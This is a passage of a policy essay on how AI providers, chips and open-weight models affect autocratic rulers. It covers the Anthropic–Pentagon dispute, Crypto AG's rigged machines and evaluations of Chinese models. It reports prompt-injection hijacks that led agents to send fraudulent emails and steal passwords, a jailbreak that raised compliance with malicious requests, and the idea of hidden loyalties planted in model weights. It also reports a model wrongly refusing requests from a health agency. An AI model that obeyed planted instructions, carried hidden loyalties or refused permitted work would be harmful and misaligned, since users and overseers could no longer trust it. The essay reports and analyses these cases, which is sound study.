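The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and barred contractors from using it for military work. On 20 November Michael said on CNBC that the department was not using Claude for "war activities" or in its supply chain. He also complained that Anthropic's terms forbade weapons development, although RedState lists that among the uses Anthropic had permitted.

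Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the department. In an internal memo that the press obtained, Amodei dismissed the deal's safeguards as "safety theater". If Barak's more favourable reading is right, the department accepted from OpenAI a limit on domestic surveillance similar to one it had rejected from Anthropic. In that case, it may have cared less about the limit than about who would decide whether an operation broke it. Both accounts may be biased, however, because Barak works for OpenAI and Amodei was describing a competitor.

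Other rivals quickly offered their models for defence and classified work, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq. Contractors had to certify that they were not using Claude, rebuild internal tools around other models, and remove it from work such as writing code and reviewing documents. This was expensive, but they only had to do it once. A contractor would have to pay again to switch back, so the threat of withdrawing Claude weakens with each contractor that leaves.

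Anthropic's refusal therefore kept its own model out of the two uses, assuming the department kept to the contract while it had Claude. The department could still look for another model to do the same work. A refusal can act as a check on the state only if the other capable companies also refuse or their models are much worse.

Anthropic had more leverage in cybersecurity. In April it announced Mythos, a model that finds flaws in software, and briefed senior officials on it. Within days, White House officials were discussing "opportunities for collaboration" with Amodei, and according to news reports that Judge Lin cites, the National Security Agency and NASA began to use the model. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since opened a newer version, Mythos 5.2, to approved security teams in the American public sector. By their own count, some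 participants in an earlier pilot had found at least 129,000 verified flaws in four months. Government teams have to pass Anthropic's own verification programme to use the model, so Anthropic still decides which of them get access, even though the military calls it a supply-chain risk.

Anthropic also survived. Before the first injunction, more than a hundred business customers had contacted it in alarm, and it estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Yet on 19 November it listed its shares on the Nasdaq and raised 81.3 billion dollars, the most any company has raised in a stock market listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. This is weak evidence of how the company would have fared without the injunction, which had protected it from most of the measures for nearly eight months. Lin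 made the same point when the government cited Anthropic's growth during that period as proof that it had not been harmed.

### A promise in a contract and a refusal in the weights

The two courts also looked at different kinds of refusal. Lin concentrated on the usage policy, a purely contractual limit. If an officer had loaded the phone records of ten million Americans into Claude Gov, the contract would not have stopped the program from analysing them, and Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block requests. A company that hosts the service itself can cut a customer off, as Microsoft did with an Israeli military unit in 2025.

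The majority in Washington paid more attention to refusals that Anthropic trains into the model. The model declines these tasks itself, so nobody at the company has to notice them. This can go wrong, as it did in 2025 when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, presumably because a health official's questions about dangerous diseases can look like a terrorist's. Anthropic worked with the agency to solve the problem.

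A ruler needs only the company's signature to remove a contractual limit, and he may be able to get it by threatening executives, but he needs engineers to remove a trained refusal. If he forces the company's own engineers to retrain the model, he has to trust that they have done it properly and added nothing else. If he has the model's weights, his own engineers can try to remove the refusal by fine-tuning, though this may weaken the model's other abilities. They could also split the forbidden job into small pieces that look harmless, like the single tax file in Barak's example.

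Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution. In the version published in January 2026, the company says it wants Claude to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power, even if the request comes from Anthropic, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Such seizures have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, whom AI could replace. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider how someone is gaining it, whether courts, elections or a free press can hold that person to account, and how openly they are acting.

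The constitution describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, so it doesn't show how Claude would behave in a real coup. Anthropic also says that the document does not fully fit some of its specialised models. An autocrat answers to no court or election, so a model that applied these tests consistently might refuse to help him consolidate his power at all. If he understood the document, he would probably buy a different product. But a model that was given only one routine file at a time might never apply the tests.

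Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, in *Law-Following AI* (2025), propose basing AI refusals on the law instead of a company's values. They want developers to design AI agents that refuse to break a core set of laws, including constitutional and criminal law, even when the user insists. They fear "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their users and willing to commit crimes for them. They are especially concerned about governments using henchmen, which would not refuse illegal orders as human officials can.

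This resembles the department's demand for all lawful uses, but differs over who decides what is lawful. Under the department's terms, its own lawyers would decide and the model would carry out the order. A law-following agent would make its own judgement and might refuse. It would not have met Amodei's concern, which was about surveillance the law does not yet forbid. In an autocracy, the ruler can also change the law. If he decreed that his police could detain anyone without charge, a law-following agent would help them do it. At best it might force him to publish a decree first, so that people would know what he was doing.

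### Should a company have a veto?

The usual objection to Anthropic's refusal is that nobody elected the company. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic’s Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* agrees with both of Anthropic's limits and calls the designation "a brazen abuse of power", but argues that the people and their elected representatives should set such limits in a democracy. A company that attaches them to defence contracts is making a decision that Congress could make. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, which takes the government's side, similarly argues that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. It adds that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage.

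The reply is that Anthropic declined to sell something but did not forbid anyone to do anything. Amodei acknowledged that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and he repeatedly offered to help it switch to another provider. Lin's ruling left the department free to choose any vendor. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports the same point from the time of the May hearing, that the government need not buy a model that doesn't meet its needs.

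This reply works well only when there are several good providers. If no other model could do the job, Anthropic's refusal to sell would determine what the military could do, much more like a veto. The objection is therefore strongest when a refusal would also be most effective as a check. People who want companies to restrain governments have to accept that companies could also use that power to serve their owners or to block a policy that voters had chosen.

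The objection is weaker when the ruler is an autocrat, because he does not speak for voters either. But this doesn't make the company's judgement any better. Its executives might refuse to help him persecute a minority or to let him tax their firm.

### Protections an autocracy would lack

Anthropic could hold out largely because punishing it was slow, public and legally risky. Judge Lin suspended most of the measures within four weeks, and later made the government produce its reasons, which were weak. In most autocracies no judge could safely do this, so Hegseth's order to boycott the company would have remained in force, even though the government eventually admitted it had no legal basis.

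Amodei could also make his case in the press. Lin found that this helped provoke the punishment, but it also brought the company allies. Employees of OpenAI and Google, retired military officers and 149 former judges filed arguments on Anthropic's side in Washington. An engineer at a state-approved firm who publicly supported a rival's defiance of the ruler would take a very different kind of risk.

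Anthropic's other customers gave it income that the government did not control. A company in an autocracy may also have private customers, but those customers need licences, permits and the ruler's goodwill, and would probably drop the company as soon as he showed displeasure. He could also arrest its executives. In the earlier example, such a ruler could force the company to comply for far less than 15, so he would have little reason to accept its restrictions, however much he needed the system.

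Builders may still disagree with a ruler who makes open refusal this dangerous. An engineer who would go to prison for objecting to a model's purpose has more reason to secretly train the model to resist being used that way.

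## Dependence on foreign providers

A ruler who rents AI agents from a foreign company cannot jail its executives or force its engineers to retrain the model. At most he can arrest the people it sends to his country, and they may know very little. In 1992 Iran arrested a salesman from Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines. He did not know that the machines he sold were rigged, according to *How CIA-owned company spied on allies, adversaries for half century*, a Washington Post investigation carried by Gulf News.

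A foreign provider also answers to another government. That government can forbid the company to serve the ruler, demand the data he has given the company, or press it to train its models in a particular way. The company and its government may disagree about whether to serve him. Sanctions can force the company to drop a customer it wants to keep, or it may drop one its government considers an ally.

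### Cutting a customer off

In 2025, Microsoft withdrew services from Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit. The unit was in the same position as any state body that keeps its files on a foreign company's computers. Israel holds contested elections, however, so this is not a case of a company restraining an autocrat.

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that the unit was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls it had collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Nine days later, Microsoft's *statement on the issues relating to technology services in Israel and Gaza* (2025) announced a formal review by an outside law firm and noted that the company's standard terms prohibit this use. Microsoft was already under pressure over its work for the Israeli military, which the Associated Press had investigated in February. The New Arab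 reports that a dozen employees lost their jobs or faced arrest after protesting against that work.

On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's subscriptions, including particular cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft's reviewers looked only at the company's own records, such as financial statements and emails, and not at the ministry's files. They found evidence that the ministry was using storage in the Netherlands and AI services, which supported parts of the Guardian's report. Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information that Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy commitments. A provider that keeps such commitments may therefore learn of a breach of its terms only if someone on the customer's side talks to a journalist.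 If AI agents had replaced most of the unit's staff, fewer people could have talked to one.

Unit 8200 appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the Guardian's article, before Microsoft acted, according to a later Guardian report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud service. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's questions, so it is unclear whether this happened. Microsoft stopped its own part in the surveillance but continued to provide cybersecurity services to Israel. Nothing suggests that the surveillance ended.

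A customer can copy many files in the 50 days that passed between the article and the cut-off, but he cannot copy a rented model, because he never had its weights. Suppose a ruler's rented agents handle pension payments, and his engineers need 60 days to rebuild the system around another company's model. He would be without working agents for ten days if he had 50 days' warning, and for all 60 if he had none. A company that investigates carefully before acting gives the customer time to prepare, while government sanctions can take effect on the day they are announced.

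### Crypto AG and the power to observe

A provider that wants to watch a ruler has to keep serving him. The longest known example of this is Crypto AG.

The company's founder, Boris Hagelin, had supplied the American army in the Second World War. Over dinner in Washington in 1951, he agreed with the American codebreaker William Friedman to sell his most advanced machines only to countries that the United States approved. Other customers would get older, weaker ones. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the whole company. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, gives the price as 5.75 million dollars. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON* dates their equal joint ownership from 12 June 1970 and the CIA's sole ownership from 30 June 1994. The CIA sold off the company's assets in 2018.

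The new owners helped decide whom the company hired, how it designed its machines and which countries it sold to. According to Gizmodo, the machines seemed to turn messages into random characters, but the US National Security Agency (NSA) had made the encryption weak enough to break. The NSA had not installed a separate backdoor, so a customer who opened a machine to look for a secret device would have found nothing.

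Crypto AG sold equipment to more than 120 countries. In 1981 its biggest customer was Saudi Arabia, followed by Iran, Italy, Indonesia, Iraq, Libya, Jordan and South Korea, according to The News International. Of these, only Italy was then a democracy. The customers also included several South American dictatorships that hunted down their opponents across borders in a joint campaign called Operation Condor. The National Security Archive's *Operation Condor Countries Used Crypto AG Devices* (2020) reports that these governments did not know the CIA owned the company. The machines let the CIA listen while Latin American generals plotted coups, so a foreign supplier could know about a plot before the head of state did.

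By the early 1980s, Crypto machines supplied more than half of the intelligence gathered by the NSA division that covered most of the world outside the Soviet bloc and Asia. During the hostage crisis in Tehran, President Carter regularly asked how Iran's leaders were reacting to American messages. Bobby Inman, then the NSA's director, recalled that the agency could answer about 85 percent of these questions.

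Some governments had suspected Crypto AG for years. The Soviet Union and China never bought its machines. In the 1970s, newly released documents revealed incriminating letters between Hagelin and an NSA pioneer. In 1986 President Reagan described Libyan messages about the bombing of a Berlin disco in enough detail to make clear that the Americans had read them. Iran knew that Libya used the same machines, but took six years to act on its suspicions. When it arrested the salesman, the publicity helped convince the BND that the operation was too risky. The CIA bought the BND's share and carried on for more than two decades. Schneier (2020), in *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA*, says that people had long known about the rigging and that only the documents describing it were new.

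Crypto AG's ownership stayed secret for about fifty years, but suspicion that its machines were unsafe spread much earlier and did not end sales. Sales continued partly because the company bribed officials and smeared its competitors. It once sent an executive to Riyadh with ten Rolex watches in his luggage. An official who had accepted one would have had little reason to tell his king that the machines were suspect. To drop Crypto AG, a government also needed a supplier it could trust more or codebreakers good enough to design its own machines, and many customers probably had neither.

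### How far the parallel with AI goes

A ruler who buys an AI model is in much the same position as Crypto AG's customers. He can't judge the product well, the company's real owners may not be the registered ones, and most of its staff may be honest. If he becomes suspicious, he still doesn't know whether another provider would be any better.

The parallel with Crypto AG is weaker when it comes to getting information out. Crypto AG's owners could read customers' messages because the customers sent them by radio and cable, where others could intercept them. A model that runs on the ruler's own computers, with no outside connection, sends nothing abroad even if it has a hidden loyalty. Renting is much riskier, because every question and file goes to the provider's machines. The US House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) claims that DeepSeek's app sends users' data back to China. The committee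 is a political body and a harsh critic of China, and its claim about the app doesn't apply to someone who downloads DeepSeek's weights and runs them in isolation.

An AI agent could also do more damage than a cipher machine, because it could write a ruler's orders or choose whom his police arrest, while Crypto AG's machines only exposed what he wrote. But outsiders can study AI models far more easily than they could study a government's cipher machines. Anyone with suitable computers can test an open-weight model, and several groups have looked for signs that Chinese models serve China's government.

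### Shaping behaviour: the tests of DeepSeek

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, published the government's first large evaluation of DeepSeek's models on 30 September 2025. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models with four American models on 19 sets of tests. Ticong (2025) notes in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that CAISI staff ran the DeepSeek weights on their own computers, so filters on DeepSeek's website can't explain the results.

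The political part of the evaluation used 190 questions on Chinese history and politics, according to iHLS, and the testers asked them in English and Chinese. Ticong reports that DeepSeek V3.1 repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party talking points in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones. The American models did so in 2 to 3 percent of theirs.

A ruler might worry more about the security tests. CAISI gave AI agents ordinary tasks and planted malicious instructions meant to divert them. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow these instructions than the leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails and stole passwords. A taxpayer might attack a state's tax agent this way by hiding an instruction in his tax return. R1-0528 also answered 94 percent of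 openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its refusals, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

None of this proves that DeepSeek meant to serve the Chinese government. Anyone, including Beijing's enemies, can exploit an agent that is easy to hijack. DeepSeek may have spent less effort on security. The repeated talking points could come from the training text, from an effort to obey Chinese law, or from both. The evaluators also had an interest in the result. NIST belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the findings by saying "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous.

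CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) looks for a subtler effect. CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, gave DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks and added short, irrelevant phrases to the system prompt. One version told the model it was writing code for an industrial control system based in Tibet. With 121 versions of the prompt and five attempts at each task, CrowdStrike collected 30,250 answers. Another AI model scored how secure the code was. When CrowdStrike checked 85 of its classifications against a human expert's, 91 percent were correct.

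When the prompt contained no political phrase, 19 percent of DeepSeek's answers contained vulnerable code, while 27.2 percent had severe vulnerabilities when the prompt mentioned the Tibetan control system. CrowdStrike collected only 250 answers for each version of the prompt and tested more than a hundred versions, so a few would stand out by chance. The result is more convincing because mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

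DeepSeek refused 45 percent of CrowdStrike's requests to write code for Falun Gong. Sometimes it wrote a detailed plan for the task in its working notes, then declined in a single sentence. CrowdStrike ran the weights without any outside filter, so the refusals must come from the weights themselves, and a foreign ministry that downloaded them would get the same refusals.

CrowdStrike doesn't know why the model wrote insecure code but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained it to. Chinese rules require AI services to follow "core socialist values". Training the model to comply may have taught it to associate certain names with something bad, and this association may then have affected the code it writes. If the model had learned a similar association with a ruler's country, his ministries would get worse code whenever a prompt mentioned the country, even if nobody intended it. Running the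 same prompts with and without the country's name could reveal this.

### Later tests, and the same problem in American models

Newer models show similar patterns, and the results depend heavily on language. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* covers an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. The model agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had expanded its list of questions by then, so these figures can't be compared with the earlier ones. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) found that six of eight models that answered factually in English refused or steered the conversation when asked the same questions in Chinese. A state therefore has to test a model in every language that its officials and citizens use.

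*InfoOps Bench* (2026) attributes Chinese models' reluctance to write about claims critical of China partly to political censorship, as well as to caution about propaganda. A high refusal rate could also reflect general caution about politics, so the benchmark tested nineteen models on 50 factually grounded claims of this kind, such as the statement that Taiwan is in practice independent. Ten of the models treated these claims much like other political topics.

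Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, separated the two explanations more carefully. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the names of the cities and the government, setting each request in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the request concerned China. The models also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the planned activity supported the government. This matches what researchers know of Chinese censorship, which targets collective action more than criticism. Liu and colleagues caution that they can't tell whether regulation caused the pattern.

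An autocrat outside China might buy a Chinese model expecting it to refuse to help organize protests, but the refusals seem to protect Beijing in particular. The model might help his opponents plan a march that it would not help anyone plan in China. Liu and colleagues didn't test requests about other autocracies, so he would have to test this himself.

American models have political leanings that could affect a foreign government too. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical alignment*, asked four models to rate two routine policies, a shared customs platform and a shared system for reporting cyber incidents, from 0 to 100. The prompts differed only in which foreign power supported the policy. OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 80.5 when the supporter was the United States, 66.6 when it was China and 63.2 when it was Russia. Google's Gemini averaged 85.0, 49.9 and 36.2. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also gave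 lower ratings when the supporter was China or Russia.

DeepSeek's model showed no clear difference when it gave only a number. When Chupilkin also asked for a short explanation, its score fell to 61.5 for China and 47.8 for Russia, against 74.8 for the United States. So a model's country of origin is a poor guide to its leanings, and asking for an explanation can change its answer. Chupilkin ran each combination only ten times, and some distrust of a government may be reasonable when a policy involves sharing sensitive data. Still, a ruler allied with Russia who used an American model to assess treaties might get advice against his alliance without noticing why.

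### Open-weight models as a way out

A ruler can escape some of this dependence by running an open-weight model on his own isolated computers, where its developer cannot withdraw it or monitor his use of it. He would lose some capability, though estimates of how much differ. In DeepSeek's tests, its V4 Pro model performs as well as American models about two months older. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published in May 2026, places it about eight months behind the best American models, partly because CAISI also used tests that are not public.

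NIST has since assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. It was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Its overall abilities were similar to those of an OpenAI model from the previous December, about six months earlier, and in cybersecurity it matched an Anthropic model from February, about four months earlier. These comparisons cover only released models, so the gap to the best systems inside American laboratories may be larger.

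An average lag in months also hides large differences between jobs. The table shows some of CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison.

| Task | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult hacking challenges | 71% | 32% (estimated from part of the test) |
| Rewriting programs in another programming language | 78% | 44% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% |
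| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 100% | 97% |

A ruler who wants agents to answer letters or sort tax returns may hardly notice the difference between his model and a better one. He is more likely to notice it if a foreign state uses the better model to attack his computers.

A ruler who downloads a model's weights can't tell from them how the developer trained it. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* notes that DeepSeek's disclosures about its V3 model don't make clear which training data the company collected from the web and which came from existing datasets. DeepSeek has also said that some of the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3 may have learned from those models indirectly. A ruler who chose a Chinese model to avoid American influence could therefore get some of it anyway.

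The developer may also stop publishing its models' weights, or its government may forbid it to. A ruler who depends on open-weight models can keep the one he has, but he still relies on foreigners for the next one.

### Chips as leverage

Weights are useless without computers that can run them. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion weights, which take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. Nvidia's H200, a powerful American AI chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so storing the weights alone would take five of them. A small ministry might manage with one or two machines of eight chips each, but a state that gave most of its officials' work to agents would need many thousands of chips.

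In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips to China, and a year later it extended the requirement to many other countries, including Gulf monarchies. The rules also cover chips made in Taiwan, because the factories there use American technology. Refusing a licence stops the next shipment but doesn't switch off the chips a ruler already has, so the pressure on him grows slowly, as his chips wear out and other states buy better ones.

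The United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies, shows what a ruler may accept in return for chips. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the president's brother and national security adviser, chairs the country's leading AI company, G42. Under American pressure, G42 reduced its ties with Chinese suppliers, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested 1.5 billion dollars in it and took a seat on its board. In May 2025 the UAE and US governments announced a huge data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, which G42 would build and American companies would help run. That November the US Commerce Department approved the export to G42 of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, or their equivalent, subject to security and reporting conditions.

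The arrangement gives the United States leverage because its government can refuse further licences and the American firms that run part of the campus could stop their services, which would take effect much sooner. The Emirati rulers also have leverage, because they control the land, the electricity and the police outside the campus, and have promised large investments in the United States. If they seized the data centres, they would keep the chips but probably lose future deliveries and expert maintenance. They may reasonably judge that neither side wants a confrontation.

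Governments can also sell this kind of leverage. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to approved customers in China if the United States received a quarter of the revenue. Chip controls may therefore fail to restrain autocrats if the government in charge of them prefers the revenue.

### Whom a foreign check serves

A foreign power that can restrain a ruler won't necessarily do so to protect his people. The United States could read the messages of several South American dictatorships while they were murdering their opponents. In a press report carried by The Nation Thailand, Carlos Osorio of the National Security Archive says the Crypto AG documents reinforce a belief among Latin Americans that American officials did little to stop the bloodshed. The documents contain few details of how the US government used the intelligence, so they leave open what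 it may have done privately. They do record that it passed information about Argentina's military to Britain, a friendly country, during the Falklands War.

A foreign government that reads a ruler's messages also has a reason to protect its access. If it publicly exposes a massacre that it learned about from his machines, he may stop using them, as Libya and Iran might have done after Reagan's speech. Cutting him off would end that access too, and the government may value reading his messages more than being able to cut him off.

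A foreign provider's government may prefer an autocrat to whoever would replace him. Suppose his police depend on the provider's models. The foreign government can ask him for a military base or cheaper oil, and both sides know he could lose access to the models if he refuses. An elected successor might refuse the base or switch to another provider, so the foreign government would have a good reason to keep the autocrat in office. It could even use the models to warn him of a coup.

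The Microsoft case is more encouraging, since the company acted to protect the privacy of people who were not its customers and could not vote for its customer's government. But it acted under pressure from journalists and employees, and its home government had not asked for the cut-off. A provider based in an autocracy would rarely face such pressure. Cutting off a whole state would also hurt the population if the same agents paid pensions and ran hospitals, and the ruler could blame the foreign provider for the harm.

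For these reasons, a ruler may fear a foreign provider less than his own subordinates. In Svolik's data, foreign intervention removed far fewer leaders than regime insiders did. But those figures end in 2008, when no foreign government had yet supplied the software that a ruler's guards ran on.

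## How rulers bring AI builders under their control

A ruler has far more power over builders who live in his own country than over a foreign provider. He can promote them, read their messages, take over their company or send them to prison. But he needs them to do difficult work well, and most ways of controlling them make their work slower or worse.

### The means and what they cost

| Means | What the ruler does | Cost in quality or speed | What a disloyal builder can still do |
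|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Gives builders high pay, good homes and honours | Money, and managers who promise too much to win the next bonus | Secretly accept a better offer |
| Threat | Punishes failure and disloyalty with dismissal, prison or death | Engineers hide mistakes, avoid risky ideas and emigrate if they can | Betray him when discovery seems unlikely |
| Surveillance | Puts security officers in the laboratory and makes a second engineer approve each change | Every change takes longer | Make a change that the officers don't understand |
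| State ownership | Appoints the company's managers and decides what it builds | Managers may owe their jobs to loyalty, and there may be no competitor to compare them with | Use the same access to the model as before |
| Rival teams | Pays several teams to build the same system | He buys chips twice and splits his best people between teams | Tamper with his own team's model |
| Independent inspectors | Has outsiders test each model before use | Weeks of delay, and false alarms about good models | Win over the inspectors |
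| In-house copy of the weights | Runs the model on his own computers with his own staff | The model falls behind newer ones | Leave a hidden loyalty in the weights |

Rewards and threats work only if the ruler has a fair chance of discovering a betrayal. Suppose a foreign intelligence service offers an engineer 5 million dollars to tamper with a model, and the privileges he would lose if the ruler found out are worth 10 million to him. If the chance of discovery is 20 percent, his expected loss is only 2 million, so the bribe is worth taking. To make refusing the better choice, the ruler would have to raise the value of the privileges above 25 million, add a threat of prison, or raise the chance of discovery above 50 percent. A ruler who can't judge the engineer's work would find the last of these hardest.

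Rival teams at least let him compare one model with another, though they also raise the odds that one of his models is compromised.

### An able builder or a loyal one

A ruler could instead hire people he trusts and accept that they are less skilled. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled this choice mathematically in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), which is about a ruler and his chief minister. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach, who is working on a successor to the model, describes it as the first of how autocrats weigh loyalty against competence. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), one of the two economists calls it a "toy model", which gives a rough idea of how things work but is often useless for precise forecasts.

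In the model, the ruler's enemies try to buy the minister's help, and an able minister is better at telling which of them will win. Suppose one plot in four would succeed. A minister gains 10 by joining a successful plot, loses 20 by joining a failed one, and gets nothing extra for staying loyal. A mediocre minister can't tell the plots apart, so he would lose 12.5 on average by joining one (0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 20) and always stays loyal. An able minister has the same incentives but can recognise the plots that will succeed, so he joins those and gains 10 each time.

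An AI engineer's skill can make him dangerous in the same way. If he understands how auditors test models, he knows which kinds of tampering they are likely to miss. A less skilled colleague may be just as greedy but has to assume that the auditors would catch him.

Invented numbers can illustrate the ruler's choice between an able builder and a loyal but mediocre one. The able builder produces work worth 10 but has a 10 percent chance of betraying the ruler, which would cause a loss of 50, so he is worth 5 on average. The mediocre builder produces work worth 6 and has a 1 percent chance of causing the same loss, so he is worth 5.5. The ruler does better with the mediocre builder unless inspection cuts the able builder's risk of betrayal from 10 percent to below 9 percent. If inspection also slows the able builder, reducing the value of his work to 9, the risk has to fall below 7 percent.

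The answer also depends on how much the ruler would lose if he were betrayed. With these numbers and no inspection, the able builder is the better choice only if that loss would be less than about 44. In later work, Egorov and Sonin argue that repression reduces the threat to a ruler but makes losing power worse for him, which leads him to value loyalty more. If a ruler has killed so many people that his loss would be 80, the able builder is worth 2 and the mediocre one 5.2. Handing more of the state to AI agents would also increase the loss, because a compromised model could then do more damage. The rulers who relied most on such agents might therefore choose the least able engineers to build them.

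They could do this only if mediocre engineers can build a usable system. If those engineers' agents were worth only 2, the risk of betrayal would lower their average value to 1.5, and the ruler in the original example would have to take the able builder at 5.

Skilled engineers also have less to fear from the ruler's fall because, like the competent armies Paine describes in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, they may expect to keep their positions under his successor. In *David Holloway's Interview*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, the historian mentions Nikolaus Riehl, a leading figure in Germany's wartime uranium work. After the war, Riehl made uranium metal for the Soviet bomb and became the only German to receive the highest Soviet honour, Hero of Socialist Labour.

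### Inspectors who side with the builders

An inspector helps the ruler only if he reports what he finds. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985 working paper; journal article 1986) explains why he may not.

Tirole describes an organisation with three levels. A worker makes parts, some of them faulty. A supervisor checks a sample and reports to the owner, who sees only how many parts arrive. If nobody can make secret deals, the owner can pay the supervisor the same amount whatever he reports, so the supervisor has no reason to lie. The owner can then pay the worker less when the supervisor finds many faults. If secret deals are possible, the worker can share his gains from a good report with the supervisor. In this extreme example, the owner then learns nothing from the supervisor, however much he pays.

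Tirole thinks the favours are usually not money, since cash would be evidence of a deal. He cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in French state enterprises often covered for their workers and got a more peaceful workshop in return. Defence contractors hire officials who used to deal with them, and can always claim they wanted the officials' talent. Tirole acknowledges that some of his other examples come from casual observation.

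AI inspectors would be vulnerable to all of this. Few people understand large models well enough to inspect them, so many inspectors would have trained alongside the builders or would hope to work for them later. Inspectors would also need the builders to explain the system to them. In the earlier example, an inspector who prevents 15 percent of betrayals lowers the able builder's risk to 8.5 percent and raises his value to 5.75, so the ruler should hire the able builder. If the inspector sides with the builders half the time, he prevents only 7.5 percent of betrayals, and the able builder is worth about 5.4, a little less than the mediocre one. A ruler who didn't know about the collusion would still hire the able builder, which would be a mistake.

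Most of the remedies Tirole discusses aim to keep inspectors from forming long relationships with the people they inspect. An organisation can move supervisors to new posts often, or hire outside consultants for a short time, though consultants may have limited access to information. Frequent replacement is a serious drawback for AI, because an inspector may need months to learn how a system works, and a ruler who replaced his inspectors every year would always have inexperienced ones. He could give them a fixed list of tests and no discretion, but a builder who saw the list could prepare for it. He could also set a second group of inspectors to watch the first, as some countries have police who investigate the police, but Tirole asks who would then watch the second group.

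The ruler could instead give the inspector a stake in his survival. In Tirole's analysis, collusion does no harm in the special case where the supervisor bears the whole gain or loss from the result. A ruler who puts his brother in charge of inspection comes close to this if a coup would ruin them both. The brother might still lack the knowledge to inspect the system, or he might want the throne himself.

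State ownership doesn't solve the problem either. Tirole tentatively suggests that public firms can be harder to control than private ones. Many are monopolies, so supervisors can't compare their results with a competitor's. Public firms also have an extra level of supervision at which collusion can occur. A ruler who merged his country's AI companies into one state firm would get obedient managers but lose the easiest way to judge their competence.

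### Beria and the bomb physicists

The Soviet atomic bomb project is a useful historical test because Stalin depended on experts whose work he could not judge, and he had complete power over them. After Hiroshima he gave the project to a special committee under Lavrenti Beria, who had run the secret police. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on it, most of them miners, prospectors and builders. Stalin could conscript as many labourers as he wanted, but only a small group of physicists could tell them what to build.

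Stalin had not always valued physicists. Physics Today's *The life and fate of a Soviet physicist* describes Lev Shubnikov, who made pioneering discoveries in magnetism and low-temperature physics. The secret police executed him at 36, in November 1937, on a false charge of treason. Once Stalin wanted an atomic bomb, he gave physicists resources, comfort and a modest amount of academic freedom.

Beria never came to trust the scientists because, according to a review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books, they would not always think what they were told to think. He put a representative in every nuclear plant to watch the staff and act as a kind of deputy director. Yuli Khariton, who ran the weapons laboratory, told Holloway that one of these men had told him at a banquet how many letters he received denouncing Khariton. "But don't worry," the man added. "I don't believe any of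 them." Khariton was Jewish, had studied in Cambridge, and had a mother in Jerusalem, and any of these facts could have ruined him had he been less useful.

The representatives could report on the physicists' conversations but not check their physics. When the first Soviet reactor started up in December 1946, Beria asked how he could be sure it was working. At another plant, he asked the physicist Anatoly Alexandrov how he could know that a piece of metal was really plutonium. Alexandrov told him to feel that it was warm. Beria replied that someone could have heated it. Alexandrov invited him to stay all night and see that it didn't cool down, and Beria walked off.

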